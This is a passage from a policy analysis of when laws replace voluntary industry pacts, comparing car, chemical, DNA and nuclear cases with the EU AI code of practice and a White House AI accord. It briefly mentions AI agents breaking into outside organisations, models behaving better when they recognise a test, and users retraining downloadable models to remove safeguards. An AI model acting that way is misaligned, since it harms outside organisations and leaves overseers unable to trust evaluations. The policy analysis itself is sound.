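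Laws followed seven of the eight pacts, two to 17 years later. Only the laws on car emissions, chemical plants and automatic braking covered the pact's whole territory. The other four came from one or two states or a province. If replacement requires a law at the same level of government as the pact, only three of the eight pacts have been replaced.

### Testing the predictors

Holdouts, the companies that stay outside a pact, explain the chemical case but little else. Members of the American chemical association ran 7 per cent of the dangerous sites, and the government and the industry both pointed to the other 93 per cent when they asked for a law. But laws also followed pacts that covered most of their industry. The car makers in the braking pact sold nearly every new car in the country, those in the European pledge sold about nine in ten, and Tesla was the only notable absentee from the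 repair pacts. Hundreds of DNA suppliers stayed outside their industry's consortium for nearly 17 years before any American state required them to screen orders.

Holdouts seem to matter more for what a law requires. The chemical security law and the federal DNA bills require outsiders to do roughly what members already do, whereas the laws on repair data and braking require something new of everyone.

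Among the replaced pacts, only the European car makers plainly missed their target. The shortfall was obvious by 2005 and the regulation came in 2009, but EU lawmakers also had a second reason to act, since they wanted 120 grams of CO2 per kilometre and the pledge had promised only 140. American car makers fitted the brakes they had promised, and most garages got their repair data. More pacts may have failed than the record suggests, because it is hard to show that a vague target was missed. Most of the 2023 AI pledges were vague, and California's legislators had nearly finished their bill before anyone published a score of how well companies had kept them.

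Weak sanctions are too common among the eight pacts to explain much. Only the pact among nuclear operators penalizes poor performers financially, through their insurance premiums, and it is also the only one that no law has replaced. This suggests that financial sanctions may help a pact last, but the nuclear operators had nearly every other advantage too, so the premiums may have contributed little. Laws replaced the other seven pacts after two to 17 years, a range that the lack of financial sanctions can't explain.

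Changing technology has a better record as a predictor. Repair data went wireless, and automatic braking systems came to do more than the pact's test required. In both cases legislators or voters demanded far more than the signatories had promised, even though the signatories had mostly kept their promises. But chemical plants and European cars changed little in the relevant respects, and mandatory rules still followed. A pact that falls behind its technology is probably at risk of being replaced by a stricter law, but one that keeps up can also be replaced.

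Car makers gave American and Canadian garages much the same promise, but only the American campaigners could put a law on a ballot, and they got one in half the time it took the Canadians. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of whether a way around the legislature speeds up regulation. The two countries differ in other ways, so a single pair can't settle the question.

In six of the seven cases, the body that made the first law was not the one that had arranged the pact. For example, NHTSA brokered the braking pact but Congress ordered the rule, and California legislated on AI after the White House had collected the pledges. The exception is the European CO2 pledge, which the Commission accepted and later proposed a law to replace, though Parliament had wanted limits all along.

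This means less than it seems to, because almost every pact has some legislature outside it. Congress was outside the nuclear operators' pact, and in 1982 it ordered binding rules on training. The number of bodies that can act may matter more. Nuclear operators have one national legislature to worry about, since American states can't regulate radiation safety, while an AI developer has fifty states, Congress and the EU.

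Signatories who want a law don't reliably get one soon. Chemical companies got one within about two years of backing the idea, but DNA suppliers had been lobbying for sensible regulation since 2006. The European car makers and the makers in the braking pact wanted no law and got one anyway. As with holdouts, signatories' support has a clearer effect on what a law contains than on whether or when it passes. A law that signatories support tends to copy the pact, as California's AI law largely did and as the repair bill before Congress would.

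Shocks are the hardest predictor to judge because they usually came before the pacts. The accident at Three Mile Island led to the nuclear operators' institute, Bhopal to Responsible Care, and the September 2001 attacks to the chemical security code. Congress passed laws after all three, but only the chemical plant security law, passed five years after the attacks, replaced a pact. In none of the eight cases did a disaster during a pact's life lead to a law soon afterwards. The pandemic comes closest, since federal activity on DNA screening increased sharply after it, but Congress still hasn't passed a bill. After AI agents broke into outside organisations in 2026, the immediate result in Washington was another pact.

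### How much eight cases can carry

With eight pacts and seven predictors, a pattern could easily be a coincidence. Only the nuclear operators' pact has escaped a law altogether, so any feature unique to it will appear to protect against regulation. If each of seven features belonged to just one of the eight pacts, chosen at random, the chance that the nuclear pact would have at least one of them is 1 − (7/8)⁷, or about 61 per cent.

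The cases are also hand-picked, and pacts that faded quietly are missing. The eight are not fully independent, since four involve car makers and six are American.

So few cases can rule out some general claims, but estimating the probability that a new pact will be replaced still takes judgement. The braking pact shows that laws can replace pacts that haven't failed, and the DNA consortium shows that widespread holdouts don't always bring a law quickly. California took two years and DNA suppliers waited 17, and both are plausible precedents for the accord.

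### Studies of many agreements

Researchers have also studied dozens of voluntary programmes with much larger samples. Most of these studies concern the environment, and nearly all measure whether the programmes work, with little attention to whether a law later replaces them.

Many firms sign up to voluntary programmes and then do very little. WasteWise, which the American Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up in 1994, asks organisations to set their own goals for cutting waste and report on them every year. There is no penalty for not reporting, and only about a fifth of members reported in 1999. Delmas and Keller (2005), in *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs*, sent a questionnaire to all 947 members that winter. Members were more likely to report if they had joined to learn about cutting waste and get on better with the EPA, or if their chief executive supported the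 programme. They were less likely to report if they had joined because it was free.

Members that joined in 1999 also reported less, and Delmas and Keller suggest that latecomers had learned that nobody enforced the rule. But the questionnaire went out that December and January, so some of them may not have had a year's results to report. Only 106 members replied, and those that had reported results were overrepresented among them. Delmas and Keller call their results "suggestive rather than definitive".

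Climate Challenge offers firmer evidence about latecomers. American electric utilities and the Department of Energy started the programme in 1995 to reduce greenhouse gases, and the utilities hoped it would head off climate legislation. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) compared 83 utilities that took part with 49 that did not. Overall, participants cut their emissions per unit of electricity no more than non-participants. The 62 early joiners made larger cuts than non-participants, but the 21 late joiners did not. The estimated relative cut was about 14 per cent for early joiners and less than 2 per cent for participants as a whole.

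Early joiners had also been under more pressure. Their states sent more environmentally minded politicians to Congress, they spent more on dealing with regulators, and they were more often among the biggest sellers in their state. The AI commitments of 2023 look similar on the surface, since the first seven companies scored well above those that joined in September in Wang and colleagues' study. A company that joins after a pact has become respected can get the same public credit for less work.

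The EPA's 33/50 programme, started in 1991, had the largest measured effect. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The EPA invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 joined. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, followed 319 manufacturers, allowing for the possibility that companies already planning to cut pollution were more likely to join. They estimate that taking part reduced releases by more than 45 per cent of the participants' 1990 level, with at least 70 per cent of the effect coming in the first year.

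In return, participants' plants also faced between 26 and 37 per cent fewer inspections by 1995, depending on the statistical model, and were 44 per cent less likely to face an enforcement action. The EPA had said officially that it would give them no such relief. Companies that had recently attracted inspectors were more likely to join, as one would expect if they hoped for relief.

Innes and Sam come closest to addressing replacement. Companies joined more readily in states where the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had more members per head, which gives some support to the idea that they joined to forestall tighter rules. The study doesn't show whether they succeeded.

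The size of the 33/50 program's effect is disputed. A law and an international treaty were already forcing reductions in some of the chemicals. Resources for the Future's *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work* mentions a study that excluded the two chemicals covered by the treaty and found that participants' emissions rose.

*The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs* compares voluntary programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. The estimated cuts ranged from zero to 28 per cent, with the 33/50 programme achieving the largest. Energy and climate programmes all achieved less than 10 per cent, and typically about 5. Strong incentives affected the size of the cuts less than one might expect, but they greatly increased participation. Britain's climate agreements, which came with an energy tax, covered about 12,000 sites, nearly all those eligible. Morgenstern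 and Pizer, who led the project, conclude that deep cuts in pollution require mandatory programmes.

*Using regulation as a last resort* (2015) is the broadest review. The RSPB, a British bird conservation charity, scored 161 voluntary schemes on whether they hit their targets, how ambitious the targets were and how many firms took part. It found that 82 per cent did poorly on at least one of the three. These weaknesses compound each other. If the goal is a 20 per cent cut, half the firms join and four-fifths of those meet the goal, the industry achieves a cut of only 8 per cent.

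Of the schemes that came with other policies or a credible threat of regulation, 34 per cent scored medium or better on every measure the RSPB could assess, against 8 per cent of the rest. This is the best statistical support for the importance of a threat, but it is fairly weak. The RSPB, a charity that campaigns for environmental regulation, found the schemes through web searches and relied partly on industries' own reports. It had data on all three measures for fewer than one scheme in five, and the comparison group includes schemes for which it had no information about threats.

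Threats may even backfire inside the firm. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of firms that reported their own violations, and that those firms improved. So inspection appears to help self-regulation more than threats do, and self-regulation works worst for the firms that most need regulating.

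Financial penalties don't always make voluntary pledges work. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) had participants pledge emissions targets, with financial penalties in some versions and peer evaluation in others. The agreements did not reduce emissions.

None of this directly predicts whether a pact will be replaced, because a pact's performance doesn't always determine its survival. The braking pact did everything it promised, and Congress still ordered a rule. Weak programmes can also last for years. The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (2014) describes severe limits in Performance Track, one of the EPA's best-known schemes, and adds that the agency was still running dozens of voluntary programmes. Delmas and Montes-Sancho say they did not assess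 whether Climate Challenge changed any political outcome, which would have required separating its effect from other political influences.

### The EU code and the accord

The same seven questions give very different answers for the two current AI texts.

| Question | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of a law | Law already in force | Weak in Congress in 2026, stronger in some states |
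| Who is outside | Meta, all Chinese developers, and xAI for two chapters | Microsoft, Amazon and all foreign developers |
| Target for each firm | Legal duties on each provider, in broad terms | Dates for each company, which writes its own standards |
| Checks and sanctions | EU officials can examine models and impose fines | Auditors the companies hire, no sanction |
| Technology out of scope | Possible, since the Act presumes high risk from training compute | Less likely, since the text sets no technical limit |
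| Outside lever | European Parliament and national governments | Congress and state legislatures |
| Signatories who want a law | Already bound by one | Anthropic does, and the text leaves the possibility open |

The EU code has already been replaced in the usual sense, because the AI Act binds companies whether or not they signed the code. The code could still last for decades alongside the law, as the nuclear operators' training scheme has, but its future depends mostly on the Act's. The Commission has been relaxing the EU's car limits, and if lawmakers similarly softened the AI Act, they would weaken the code too, perhaps without changing its text.

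Officials could also decide that the code requires too little. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, it will have to judge two signatories on incidents during testing. A finding against either would suggest that a company can sign the code and still break the law.

The accord is harder to classify. It resembles the braking pact in that the federal government was involved in both and each company has its own deadlines. But anyone with a test track could repeat the braking test, while each of the accord's signatories decides what its own controls must achieve. Outsiders will easily see if a company has no auditor, but they may never learn that its auditor was lenient.

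The accord also lacks the shared target that the ten-firm example depends on. Each company can finish its audit whatever the others do, so Microsoft's absence doesn't stop Google from keeping its promise, and no signatory has reason to think its own good behaviour is what prevents a law.

The AI accord is closer to the American climate programmes of 1993 in the strength of the regulatory threat behind it, since those programmes came after the proposed energy tax had already failed. It is more like the American repair pact in that the companies made their deal with the White House, and bodies outside the deal can still legislate.

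### Five ways AI differs

Technology moves faster in AI than in any of the earlier cases. The repair data and braking cases suggest that this should make replacement more likely. Car makers had six years to fit brakes that were already on sale, while the first White House text of 2023 defined its scope by reference to models that were soon out of date.

The opposing view is that fast change also puts legislators off. American officials preferred guidance to regulation on DNA screening partly because they could revise it as the science changed. Regulation can also be slow, and the braking rule that Congress ordered in 2021 will take effect in 2029 at the earliest. A law can even be out of date when it passes. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that existing thresholds count only the computing used to train a model. Developers can now get much of the same ability by having a smaller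 model try a problem many times or reason for longer. In Ansari's example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train might need only 10²⁴ if the model uses more computing when it answers, which would put it below both the European and the Californian thresholds.

The results of an AI pact are also harder to measure, which probably makes replacement less likely, at least by the European car makers' route. Anyone could compare the car makers' average of 160 grams of CO2 per kilometre with their target of 140. No equivalent number exists for whether a developer has a model under control, and models that recognise a test may behave better during it. Without an agreed measure, a failing pact can appear to be working for a long time, and legislators who want to replace it have little evidence to use against it.

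But vagueness can also make regulation more likely. California's legislators dealt with the lack of a number by writing a disclosure law, which doesn't need one. Without a yearly figure to reveal a gradual failure, the first visible sign may be a serious accident, and a law written after an accident is unlikely to be as mild as California's. The chemical industry had a similar worry about plants outside its pact.

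No single law can reach every AI developer. This makes replacement somewhat less likely in Washington, where opponents can argue that American companies would bear the cost while Chinese ones caught up. Enforcement is also technically difficult. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models while they are in use. The basic technology for 15 is already used commercially, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models. Once anyone can download a model, users can also retrain it to remove its built-in safeguards.

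However, a law can cover every company that sells in a country, wherever the company is based. The EU's car limits apply to Toyota as well as Volkswagen, and the DNA bill in the Senate would cover any company that sells to American customers. The AI Act already works this way. Foreign competition may give domestic developers a reason to want a law, as long as it also covers their foreign competitors. Such a law is harder to apply to downloadable models, because their makers may have no office, customers or revenue in the country.

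Several AI developers ask for rules, which favours replacement more than any other feature of the industry. Anthropic backed California's law, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a national one. Few of the earlier industries asked for rules as openly. The European car makers fought limits, and the car makers in the braking pact sued over the standard.

Requests for regulation deserve some suspicion, though. The DNA suppliers asked for it for years and got little. OpenAI opposed California's first, stricter bill. Companies that ask for a federal law may mainly want relief from state laws, and a federal law that gave them that relief would count as replacing the voluntary pact even if it left them with fewer duties.

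Finally, the current administration seems to use voluntary arrangements partly to prevent binding rules, as the ban on mandatory licensing in its June executive order suggests. In the European case, the Commission instead used the prospect of a law to get a better promise from industry. A government that openly prefers the pact weakens the threat of regulation, and as long as Trump can veto bills, a strict federal law is unlikely.

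Satisfying the national government may delay a law without preventing one. The Canadian repair standard satisfied the national government, but Quebec legislated anyway. NHTSA refused in 2017 to write a rule on automatic braking, and less than five years later Congress ordered it to write one.
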